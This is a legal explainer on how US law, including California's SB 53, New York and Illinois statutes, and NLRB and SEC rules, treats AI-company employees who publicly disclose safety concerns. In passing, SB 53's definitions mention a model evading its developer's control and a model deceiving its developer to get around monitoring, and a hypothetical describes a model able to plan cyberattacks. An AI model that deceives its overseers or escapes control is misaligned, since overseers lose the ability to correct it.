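# How companies respond when employees make AI safety concerns public before they are resolved internally

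## What a public disclosure is and what a company can do about it

Some employees at companies that build advanced AI systems learn of a system's dangers through their work before anyone outside can see them. An employee who concludes that a system or practice is unsafe usually reports it through an internal channel, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. A public disclosure occurs when the employee tells the press, social media users or the general public while the matter is still open inside the company. A report to a public authority with power to act on it goes through an external channel, and US law treats it very differently from a public disclosure.

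AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the events that brought the subject wide attention in 2024. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April and refused to sign an exit contract that would have barred him from criticising the company. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign such contracts or risk losing equity they had already earned. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called on AI companies to let staff voice concerns about risk. Public resignations have continued since. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, posting a thread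 of warnings on X as he left.

Executives and employees often disagree about whether a concern is still open. Executives may regard it as closed because they heard the argument and decided to go ahead, while the employee regards it as open because the danger remains. A deadline for responding helps settle this. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gives the example of a company whose policy promises an answer within 30 days on how it will address a concern. He considers it acceptable for an employee who hears nothing in that time to talk to a reporter, keeping confidential detail to a minimum. He condemns an employee who skips a working process and posts a rant containing the company's intellectual property. Saunders signed the 2024 letter, so his standard comes from someone on the employees' side.

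### Who speaks, who is told, what is told

Three facts about a disclosure largely determine which company responses are legal and which are wise.

Public disclosures differ in who makes them. A current employee has a job to lose, a departing one may have been offered an exit agreement, and a dismissed one may already have a legal claim. Speakers also differ in whether they give their names. Of the thirteen signatories in 2024, six stayed anonymous, four of them still at OpenAI, while Neel Nanda signed under his own name as a current employee of Google DeepMind. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that more than two dozen unnamed sources described disputes over safety inside the two companies to the news site Axios. A company cannot discipline a person it cannot identify, so it tends to respond to an anonymous disclosure by trying to find the source. The number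 of speakers matters too. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman for CNN, reports that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to regulate the technology. No employer can easily dismiss a group of that size, and federal labour law gives some protection to employees who act together over their working conditions, which it calls concerted activity.

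Disclosures also differ in who hears them, from a manager or the board to a regulator, a journalist or the public. The 2024 letter proposed that employees first use an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and go public only if that process fails or does not exist. Employees of AI companies may also talk to outside safety researchers, a group that older whistleblower laws hardly address. These researchers usually have no official power, so telling them about a concern does not count as reporting it to an authority. It is not publication either, and for some employees talking to outside evaluators is part of the job.

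Companies and employees most often differ in how they describe the information that was disclosed. Saunders separates confidential information from public information and personal opinion. Within confidential information, he singles out trade secrets and other intellectual property, meaning knowledge of how a system works that a competitor could use to copy it. The distinction matters because a confidentiality agreement can define "confidential" as everything not yet public. For example, if managers say openly in meetings that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions, an employee who repeats this outside the company may breach the agreement without revealing anything about the technology.

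Legal protection for disclosing information can depend on who receives it. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, describes the rule for trade secrets in its guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover an employee who gives the same information to a reporter.

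News coverage often blurs these differences, especially when it uses the word "whistleblower". In several of the best-known cases, nobody went public until the company had dismissed someone. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 also began with a suspected leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, and the three published their letter only afterwards. Internal complaints, suspected leaks and public disclosures raise different legal questions, so anyone judging such a case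 should first establish what the employee had said, and to whom, before the company acted.

### The decisions in order

A company that learns of a disclosure faces a series of decisions, which usually arise in this order:

1. **Legal assessment.** The company asks whether any law makes this a protected disclosure, that is, a report for which the employer may not punish the employee. It also asks which contracts the employee signed and whether a court would enforce them. The answers limit everything that follows, since dismissing or demoting someone because of a protected disclosure is retaliation.
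2. **Investigation.** There are two things to find out: how information left the company, and whether the employee is right about the danger. An inquiry confined to the leak leaves the company knowing no more about the risk than it did before.
3. **Statement.** Staff, journalists and sometimes legislators want an answer, often before the investigation has finished. Whatever the company says about its motives may come back as evidence if the employee sues.
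4. **Personnel decision.** The company can leave the employee in place, restrict access, discipline or dismiss. If it dismisses, it should expect a dispute over whether the stated reason is a pretext, a cover for the real one.
5. **Court.** The company may sue to enforce a confidentiality agreement or protect a trade secret, or it may have to defend itself against a claim of retaliation.
6. **Correction.** The company changes the system or practice, or explains why it will not.

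Correction is listed last because companies tend to get to it last, though the law doesn't require them to wait. If the employee is right, the danger continues while the company takes the earlier steps. OpenAI moved much faster in 2024. The day after Vox published its article on the exit agreements, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, and OpenAI later promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. But withdrawing a contract clause is much easier than addressing a concern about a model that the company is about to release or already sells.

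### At-will employment and the First Amendment

The default rule for personnel decisions favours the employer. Most private employment in the United States is "at will", meaning either side may end it at any time, for any reason that the law does not forbid. California, home to most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), has a Labor Code provision that lets either party end an employment with no specified term by giving notice to the other (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). Kragie (2023), in *Free Speech Rights in Private Employment?*, calculates that the at-will rule covers up to 78.8 percent of American workers, and describes it as unique among developed democracies. He also reports that about three-quarters of American workers overestimate their rights at work, as some AI researchers who speak out presumably do.

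An employer can generally dismiss an at-will employee without a good reason, but in a dispute over safety the exceptions matter more than this rule. An individual contract or a union agreement can require a reason for dismissal. Statutes forbid dismissal for particular reasons, including retaliation. Courts in many states also bar dismissals for reasons that violate clearly established public policy, although LawAI warns that employees can seldom predict whether a court will apply this doctrine to them. CalChamber, a California employers' association, tells members in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone will not protect them against most wrongful-termination lawsuits or retaliation charges. Once a dismissed employee can point to a protected disclosure, the company will in practice have to give its reason for the dismissal and support it.

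The First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee of the US Constitution, does not protect employees against a private company, though they sometimes appeal to it, because it restricts government. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that it "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". Kragie cites a federal appeals court ruling that rejected the claim of a dismissed newspaper employee. The court said that a private employer is "legally incapable of violating anyone's First Amendment rights" and that any such rights in the case belonged to the newspaper. Legislatures can go further than the Constitution, and a majority of states protect at least some speech or conduct outside working hours. An employee's protection therefore has to come from a statute, a contract or a court-made doctrine.

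### Dangerous but not illegal

Many of those statutes protect only employees who report a violation of law, and AI safety concerns often don't involve one. LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. It covers violations reported to a government agency or inside the company. At the federal level, Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that an employee of an AI company may be protected if the company has broken securities law, for instance in how it marketed its technology to investors. Neither protection covers an employee who believes a system is dangerous but can't name a law the company has broken.

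*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. A routine safety test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A prosecutor might be able to apply a broad criminal statute after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain that the company has broken any law. Bullock and Arnold therefore doubted that an employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency would have had any legal remedy. The signatories of the 2024 letter likewise complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while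 many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The size of the gap varies by state. The briefing *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* notes that New York's law also covers a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. Illinois has a similar standard. California narrowed its gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a statute on frontier AI. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the statute's threshold as a foreseeable risk that one of several listed causes will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars in damage. The cyberattack in the hypothetical would fall well short of the billion-dollar threshold.

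Ganz and Koch point to another weakness that particularly affects safety staff. Some states do not consistently protect speech that is part of an employee's job, and the job of a safety researcher or red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to expose its flaws) is to find and report risks. An employer can then argue that the employee was doing their job, not whistleblowing.

Even a law that covers danger as well as illegality will usually not cover public disclosure. Bullock and Arnold observe that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect reports to government officials or inside the company, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Ganz and Koch want much stronger laws, but they call protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US" and do not recommend that legislators attempt it. They note that international best practice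 does protect public disclosure where the danger is urgent or grave, or where wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed.

A finding that the law does not protect a disclosure means only that the company may be free to punish the employee. It does not change how dangerous the model in the hypothetical is.

### What each side stands to lose

An employee can lose much more than a salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing that median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Kokotajlo said that the equity he risked by refusing to sign was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Many employees are not US citizens, and dismissal can also end their right to stay in the country, which makes it much harder to fight a case. Anyone who discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit and even criminal charges, unless the disclosure is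 covered by the immunity for confidential reports.

Speaking out has not always ended careers. AIWI records that Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind and that two other signatories, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. But all three have scarce skills and signed a letter of opinion that revealed no secrets, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to an employee who hands over an internal document.

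A company has real secrets to protect. LawAI points out that if the law protected every employee disclosure about frontier models, a competitor could obtain a rival's algorithms by hiring someone who knew them. But a harsh response can also harm the company. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. He advocates outside pressure and offers this as a judgement, but competition for researchers makes it plausible. A harsh response may also have a chilling effect, in which colleagues who saw what happened to one person keep the next concern to themselves. Ganz and Koch cite research from other industries in which whistleblowers brought 40 percent of fraud to light and internal audits 16.5 percent. Fraud is more familiar than the dangers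 of an AI model, so the figures may not carry over, but a company whose staff had stopped reporting concerns would have to rely on its audits and tests alone.

People outside the company have an interest that neither the company nor the employee fully represents. They may be living with a danger that only insiders know about. A careless disclosure could also harm them. LawAI warns that a detailed public account of what a model can do might help criminals or hostile states reproduce it.

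## Which disclosures general US employment law protects

No single US statute protects every employee who warns of a danger. Whether a company may punish a particular disclosure depends on several laws, which legislators and judges developed to deal with fraud, unsafe workplaces and union disputes. These laws set different conditions on who the employee is, what the employee believes and who hears the report.

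| Law | Whom it covers | What the employee must believe or do | Who may hear the report | The press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Private and public employees in California | Have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate, public inquiries | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Have information about a possible securities violation | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission | No |
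| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including contractors | Act solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers in confidence, or a court under seal | No |
| Dismissal against public policy | Employees in states whose courts accept the claim | Usually, report or refuse to join in conduct that offends an established public policy | Usually officials and managers | Seldom, and hard to predict |
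| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | Act with or for co-workers about working conditions | Co-workers, the employer, agencies, the press, the public | Yes |

Reports to government have the most protection and statements to journalists the least. One practical reason is that an agency can check an allegation without publishing it, while a newspaper story also reaches competitors and criminals. The National Labor Relations Act is an exception because it is meant to protect employees' bargaining power, and employees in a dispute have long appealed to the public for support.

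### California's section 1102.5

For most frontier developers, a lawyer will start with section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, it requires the employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employee who is wrong about the law can still be protected if the belief was reasonable.

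Legal protection can depend heavily on how an employee frames a report, even when the underlying danger is the same. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that releases a model with weak safeguards and misdescribes its test results. An employee who tells the state attorney general only that the model could cripple critical infrastructure may have no protection. The employee would have a much better case by reporting that the company deceived customers or investors about the tests, because laws against deception already exist.

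The section covers disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. It does not list reporters, social media followers or outside safety researchers. The omission of outside researchers matters at companies where staff work with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had accused him of talking too much to such organisations. OpenAI maintains that it dismissed him for mishandling sensitive information.

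Unlike the law in some other states, section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting the problem is part of the employee's job, so safety staff such as red-teamers have the same protection as other employees. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office for employers to display, explains that an employee is also protected if the employer merely believes that he or she has made a protected report or will make one. This protection applies, for example, when a company dismisses a researcher because it fears he or she will call the attorney general.

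The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's Inc.* (2023) that a report counts as a disclosure even when the recipient already knows about the conduct, according to Laborsphere's *California Supreme Court*. This situation is common in disputes over AI safety, since managers have usually seen the test results and decided to go ahead.

The section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, and AI companies are likely to invoke this limit. Employees are therefore safer if they describe the suspected violation and leave out the details of how the model works.

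Some employees will report to an agency and also give an interview. The law still protects them for the report, but not for the interview. A company that punishes an employee for the interview should expect the employee to argue that the report was the real reason.

### Securities law

Securities law can also apply to a privately held AI company, because it protects investors in private companies too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people for original information. If a case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. An employee who stands to lose valuable equity may find this attractive, but the payment depends on the SEC winning or settling a case, which can take years.

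SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from acting to hinder an individual from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities law violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such contact. Some critics have questioned the SEC's authority to write a rule that binds any "person", but a federal court in New York rejected that argument, according to National Law Review.

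A 2022 SEC case is relevant to companies that plan to restrict an employee's access after a report. An employee of the start-up NS8 had sent the SEC a tip. The SEC alleged, according to Cooley PubCo (2022), that an executive named Hansen left the employee with read-only access "so it looks like an error", used an administrator's account to get into the employee's computer, and then left the computer and its password in the chief executive's office. The chief executive later dismissed the employee. The SEC concluded that Hansen had violated Rule 21F-17.

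SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. According to A&O Shearman's *SEC Commissioner Dissent Highlights Challenges In Responding To Whistleblowers*, she argued that the restrictions had not stopped the employee from talking to the SEC and were a reasonable way to keep company data from private parties and the media. Her argument has some force, because a company needs to be able to stop leaks and the rule doesn't make clear which security measures it can still use once an employee has contacted the SEC. A measure the company would apply to any suspected leaker is easier to defend than one it disguises as a technical fault.

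Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from obstructing reports to the SEC, but protection against dismissal comes from other provisions. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect an employee who complained only to a manager. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers internal reports and reports to federal agencies and Congress, but it mainly protects people who work for public companies.

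Neither statute covers a leak to a newspaper. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about the company's financial controls, and they argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected them because a story in the press might lead to a government investigation. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected the argument because the statute lists who can receive a protected disclosure, and the media are not on the list.

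### Immunity for trade secrets

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code gives employees immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose trade secrets in confidential reports. The immunity covers reports to federal, state and local officials, as well as filings made under seal in a lawsuit.

Section 1833 may be most useful because it lets employees get legal advice. An employee who is unsure whether a test report reveals a violation can show it to a lawyer before deciding what to do, without fear of being sued for disclosing a trade secret. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, the provision also covers contractors and consultants, which matters because AI companies give much of their testing to outsiders. The provision does not excuse illegal acts such as breaking into a system to obtain the material.

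The immunity covers liability under trade secret law but does not bar the company from dismissing the employee. To challenge a dismissal, the employee needs section 1102.5 or a similar law, and section 1102.5 has its own exclusion for trade secrets. An employee who gives the attorney general a file of training methods might therefore defeat a trade secret suit and still have trouble getting the job back.

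### Dismissal against public policy

Where no statute applies, an employee may still be able to sue under the public-policy exception to at-will employment. Judges created this claim, which is a tort (a civil wrong for which a court can award damages). CalChamber, an employers' association, tells its members in *Whistleblower Protections* that dismissing someone who reported violations of the laws protecting investors, employees and the public would probably be unlawful even without section 1102.5.

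The closest analogy to AI safety is *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a California case about aircraft parts. A quality inspector alleged that his employer fired him for objecting internally when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court allowed the claim because federal aviation safety regulations supplied the public policy the claim required, so the inspector did not have to rely on the court's own view of what was dangerous.

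The inspector won because the government had already regulated aircraft safety. A researcher who objects to releasing a model that failed an internal test can make the same moral argument but has far fewer regulations to cite. The tort will become more useful to AI employees as legislatures write safety duties into law.

Protection also varies by state. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), New York's highest court refused to recognise a tort of wrongful discharge for an accountant who said his employer had dismissed him for exposing false accounts. Even in states that accept the tort, an employee who went to a reporter has a harder case than one who went to an official. The judge has to find a public policy that the dismissal violates, and the statutes that favour whistleblowing usually cover reports to officials and managers.

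### Employees who act together

The federal National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity, whether or not employees have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the act. Its *Concerted Activity* gives examples, including circulating a petition, refusing together to work in unsafe conditions, and joining with co-workers to talk to the media about workplace problems. The NLRB's flyer for employees, *Your rights under the National Labor Relations Act*, mentions complaints to a supervisor, a government agency, the press "or any other person", which is broad enough to include an outside safety researcher.

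A disclosure can be protected even if the employee does not believe that the company has broken any law. A company also cannot impose a blanket ban on speaking to the media. Pryzbylski's *Can You Terminate An Employee For Talking To The Press?* describes an NLRB advice memo that found a rule against doing so at any time to be unlawful.

Supervisors do not have this right, because the Act excludes anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who can effectively recommend such action. Job title does not decide who is a supervisor. A "research lead" who only coordinates a project may still be an employee under the Act, while a colleague with a less senior title who decides who works on what may be a supervisor. The exclusion is a serious gap at AI companies because the people who run teams are often the ones best placed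 to see the full extent of a danger.

For everyone else, the Act protects activity only if it is concerted and concerns working conditions. The NLRB's *Social media* explains that an employee who merely gripes alone about work is not engaged in concerted activity. One person can still qualify by speaking on the authority of co-workers, bringing a group complaint to management or trying to start group action. *When a Leak Becomes a Lifeline* (2021) cites a 2020 decision in which the NLRB ruled for a Maine hospital employee who had lost her job over a letter to a local newspaper. Her letter discussed staff shortages and supported the hospital's nurses, who were already pressing management on the subject.

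A researcher who tells a reporter that a model could help someone build a weapon is in a different position, because the researcher is speaking alone about a danger to the public. That danger has no obvious connection with pay, hours, staffing or safety at work. Coworkers' signatures would make the warning concerted, but would not make it about working conditions.

Google's 2019 dismissals show how awkward this boundary is. CBS News' *Google illegally fired two employees pushing for workplace rights, regulators say* reports that the NLRB's 2020 complaint covered two employees who had pushed for workplace rights but left out three others who had objected to Google's work with the US border agency. A complaint is only an allegation by the NLRB's prosecutors, and different prosecutors might have included different employees. But an employee who objects to a company's products or customers has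 a weaker claim than one who objects to its treatment of staff.

The wording of a statement can therefore decide whether the Act protects it. The 2024 open letter on the right to warn arose from fears about dangerous AI, but many of its requests concerned employment: an end to contracts that forbid criticism, an anonymous way to raise concerns, and no retaliation. These look like working conditions, so signatories who were current employees below supervisor level had a plausible claim to protection. A letter that only asked the company to delay a model would give its signatories a weaker claim. Group letters about a chief executive can also be protected, at least in the NLRB's past view. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk's SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024) describes a complaint over the dismissal of eight SpaceX employees after a letter called Elon Musk's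 public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment".

Even employees in a labour dispute can lose protection if they attack their employer's product. In 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in a dispute with its owner, the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company, over a new contract. Some of them handed out leaflets that disparaged the station's programmes and never mentioned the dispute. The company dismissed them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because the technicians had been disloyal. The NLRB still warns employees that they can lose protection if they publicly disparage their employer's products without connecting the complaint to a labour controversy. It warns that they can also lose protection for statements that are egregiously offensive or knowingly and maliciously false.

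The *Jefferson Standard* rule is poorly suited to AI safety disclosures. The technicians' leaflets criticized dull television programming to put pressure on the company, and the programming endangered no one. A safety researcher, by contrast, disparages a product because it is dangerous. The rule has no exception for dangerous products, so employees who want protection have to explain how the danger affects their own work, for instance because managers cut the staff who test models or punish those who report failures.

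### Californian exceptions for public statements

California has a few statutes that may protect public statements without requiring group action. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists them alongside section 1102.5. Section 232.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing information about working conditions. It does not restrict who may receive the information, so disclosures to a reporter may well be protected, but it does not permit disclosing trade secrets. Section 6310 protects complaints about unsafe working conditions. Both sections help employees with concerns about the workplace, such as a tester required to read disturbing material for hours without support, but do little for employees whose concerns are about users.

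Sections 1101 and 1102 may matter more. They forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities or coercing them into a course of political action. A letter asking the government to regulate AI, like the one from July 2026, looks much more like political activity than a leak of test results does. An employee relying on these sections would be wise to keep confidential information out of the letter, since the company can otherwise cite the leak as its reason for dismissal.

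### Enforcement in late 2026

An employee can sue a company under section 1102.5 without waiting for an agency to act. Under the National Labor Relations Act, the employee files a charge with the NLRB, and if its general counsel declines to bring a complaint, the employee generally cannot pursue the claim elsewhere. The Act's protection in practice therefore depends on how well the agency functions, and it has functioned poorly.

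The NLRB's board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because it lacked the three members needed for a quorum. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that it regained a quorum on 7 January 2026, when two new members and a new general counsel, Crystal Carey, took office. The Supreme Court has since ended board members' legal protection against removal by the president, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) warns that dismissals could again leave the board unable to act.

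The agency has also become less favourable to employees. Pierson-Scheinberg's *Top Five Labor Law Developments Of 2025* notes that Carey's interim predecessor withdrew earlier guidance on concerted activity. Law and the Workplace reports that in February 2026 Carey encouraged regional offices to police some alleged violations less aggressively. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would begin to rethink pro-union precedents.

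On 23 September, the board's decision in *Lion Elastomers* confirmed a test that makes it easier to discipline employees for misconduct during protected activity. Under the test, as Mondaq's *The NLRB Goes On A Lion Hunt* explains, the general counsel must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew, and that the activity played a part in the discipline. The employer can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same discipline for the misconduct alone. An employee who posts abuse about a manager during a safety campaign is therefore more exposed to discipline than before. But the employer can still lose if it tolerates similar abuse from other staff, because uneven treatment suggests a pretext.

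*The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026), an analysis of the agency's figures by the blog Bureaucracy Times, found that the NLRB dismissed 8,561 charges in fiscal year 2026, 49 percent more than the year before. Dismissals made up 47.1 percent of closed cases, compared with at most 30.2 percent in each of the previous nine years. The dismissals include both charges without merit and charges dismissed on procedural grounds, so the figures do not show that the agency is rejecting good claims. Since late 2025, new charges have had to wait on an unassigned list until the person filing supplies a timeline, documents and witness information. An employee who plans to file should have that material ready, which is difficult after just losing access to the company's systems.

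The SEC's current position is harder to infer from its rules. Rule 21F-17 was still in the federal code in June 2026, so a company that obstructs a report to the SEC breaks the law whatever the agency's priorities. But the NS8 case dates from 2022, when the SEC had different leadership, and even then a sitting commissioner thought the agency had gone too far. Neither companies nor employees can therefore be sure whether today's SEC would act against similar conduct.

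## What AI-specific laws in the US and the EU add

General US employment law gives little protection to an employee who believes that a lawful system is dangerous. Since 2025, legislators have tried to close this gap with laws aimed at frontier developers. California protects some employees who report a danger even when the company has broken no law, and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. New York dropped the employee protections from its law, and a federal bill has not left committee. The European Union applies its general whistleblower rules to AI, and they are the only rules among these that can protect an employee who takes such a danger to the press.

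### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers new safety duties in a chapter called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code to protect employees. The duties also matter to employees, because if their company breaches one, they can report it as a violation of law.

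SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

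The Labor Code defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
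- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Section 1107, in FindLaw's copy, excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

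This definition leaves out some serious dangers. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of vulnerable users to harm themselves in separate conversations, the harm would not come from a single incident, and it would not obviously fit any of the three causes. The danger must also be "specific and substantial". A researcher who believes the whole industry is moving too fast would struggle to meet that standard, while one who has results showing that a model failed a weapons test would have a good chance.

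#### Which employees it covers

The statute protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law only if they are a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death, injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

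A red-teamer or a security engineer who guards model weights should qualify as a "covered employee" under California's SB 53, but an engineer who trains models and comes across a colleague's failed test may not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of the term ambiguous, and an employee would have to decide whether to report before any court had settled it.

Employees outside the definition still have some protection. LawAI explains that any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects reports of illegal conduct. This could help the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical about misdescribed test results. The danger there falls short of a catastrophic risk, but a large developer would violate SB 53 if it misled the public about whether it had followed its own framework.

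SB 53's protections apply only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, and the statute mentions employees but not contractors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's narrow definition of a covered employee and says it lacks proper remedies. The article also describes employees who "warn the public", which could mislead readers because SB 53 does not protect public warnings.

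#### Who may receive a report

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information they report reveals a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the developer's duties under SB 53.

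This list does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 requires the office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee who reports a violation of law to the office can rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to government agencies generally. An employee reporting a danger that breaks no law is safer going to the attorney general.

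Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports each year. This should be the first official indication of how often employees use the law.

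#### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

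These intervals create a record of what senior people knew and when, but they do not require the company to finish an investigation or fix the problem by any date. The company could tell an employee every month for a year that it is still investigating, and the employee would gain no right to go public.

If a company punishes a covered employee and the case goes to court, the employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees in deciding whether to grant it. An appeal does not suspend the order.

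SB 53 also prohibits policies and contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. The company must tell covered employees about their rights in one of two ways. It can post notices in the workplace and give new and remote staff equivalent notice, or it can give covered employees a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law on frontier models, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no employee protections in its final form. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, much as California's law does, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not create a right for individuals to sue over violations, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws.

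According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general, and an amendment removed those protections in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* instead dates the removal to an earlier amendment of the bill. The law firm Davis Polk confirms that the final version has no whistleblower protections, so the timing doesn't affect employees today. However, articles about earlier drafts can mislead employees into thinking the act protects them.

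New York employees can still use section 740 of the general Labor Law. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that this law protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee need not work in safety or show that more than 50 people are at risk. An engineer outside safety who reports dangerous but legal conduct may therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though California has the AI-specific statute.

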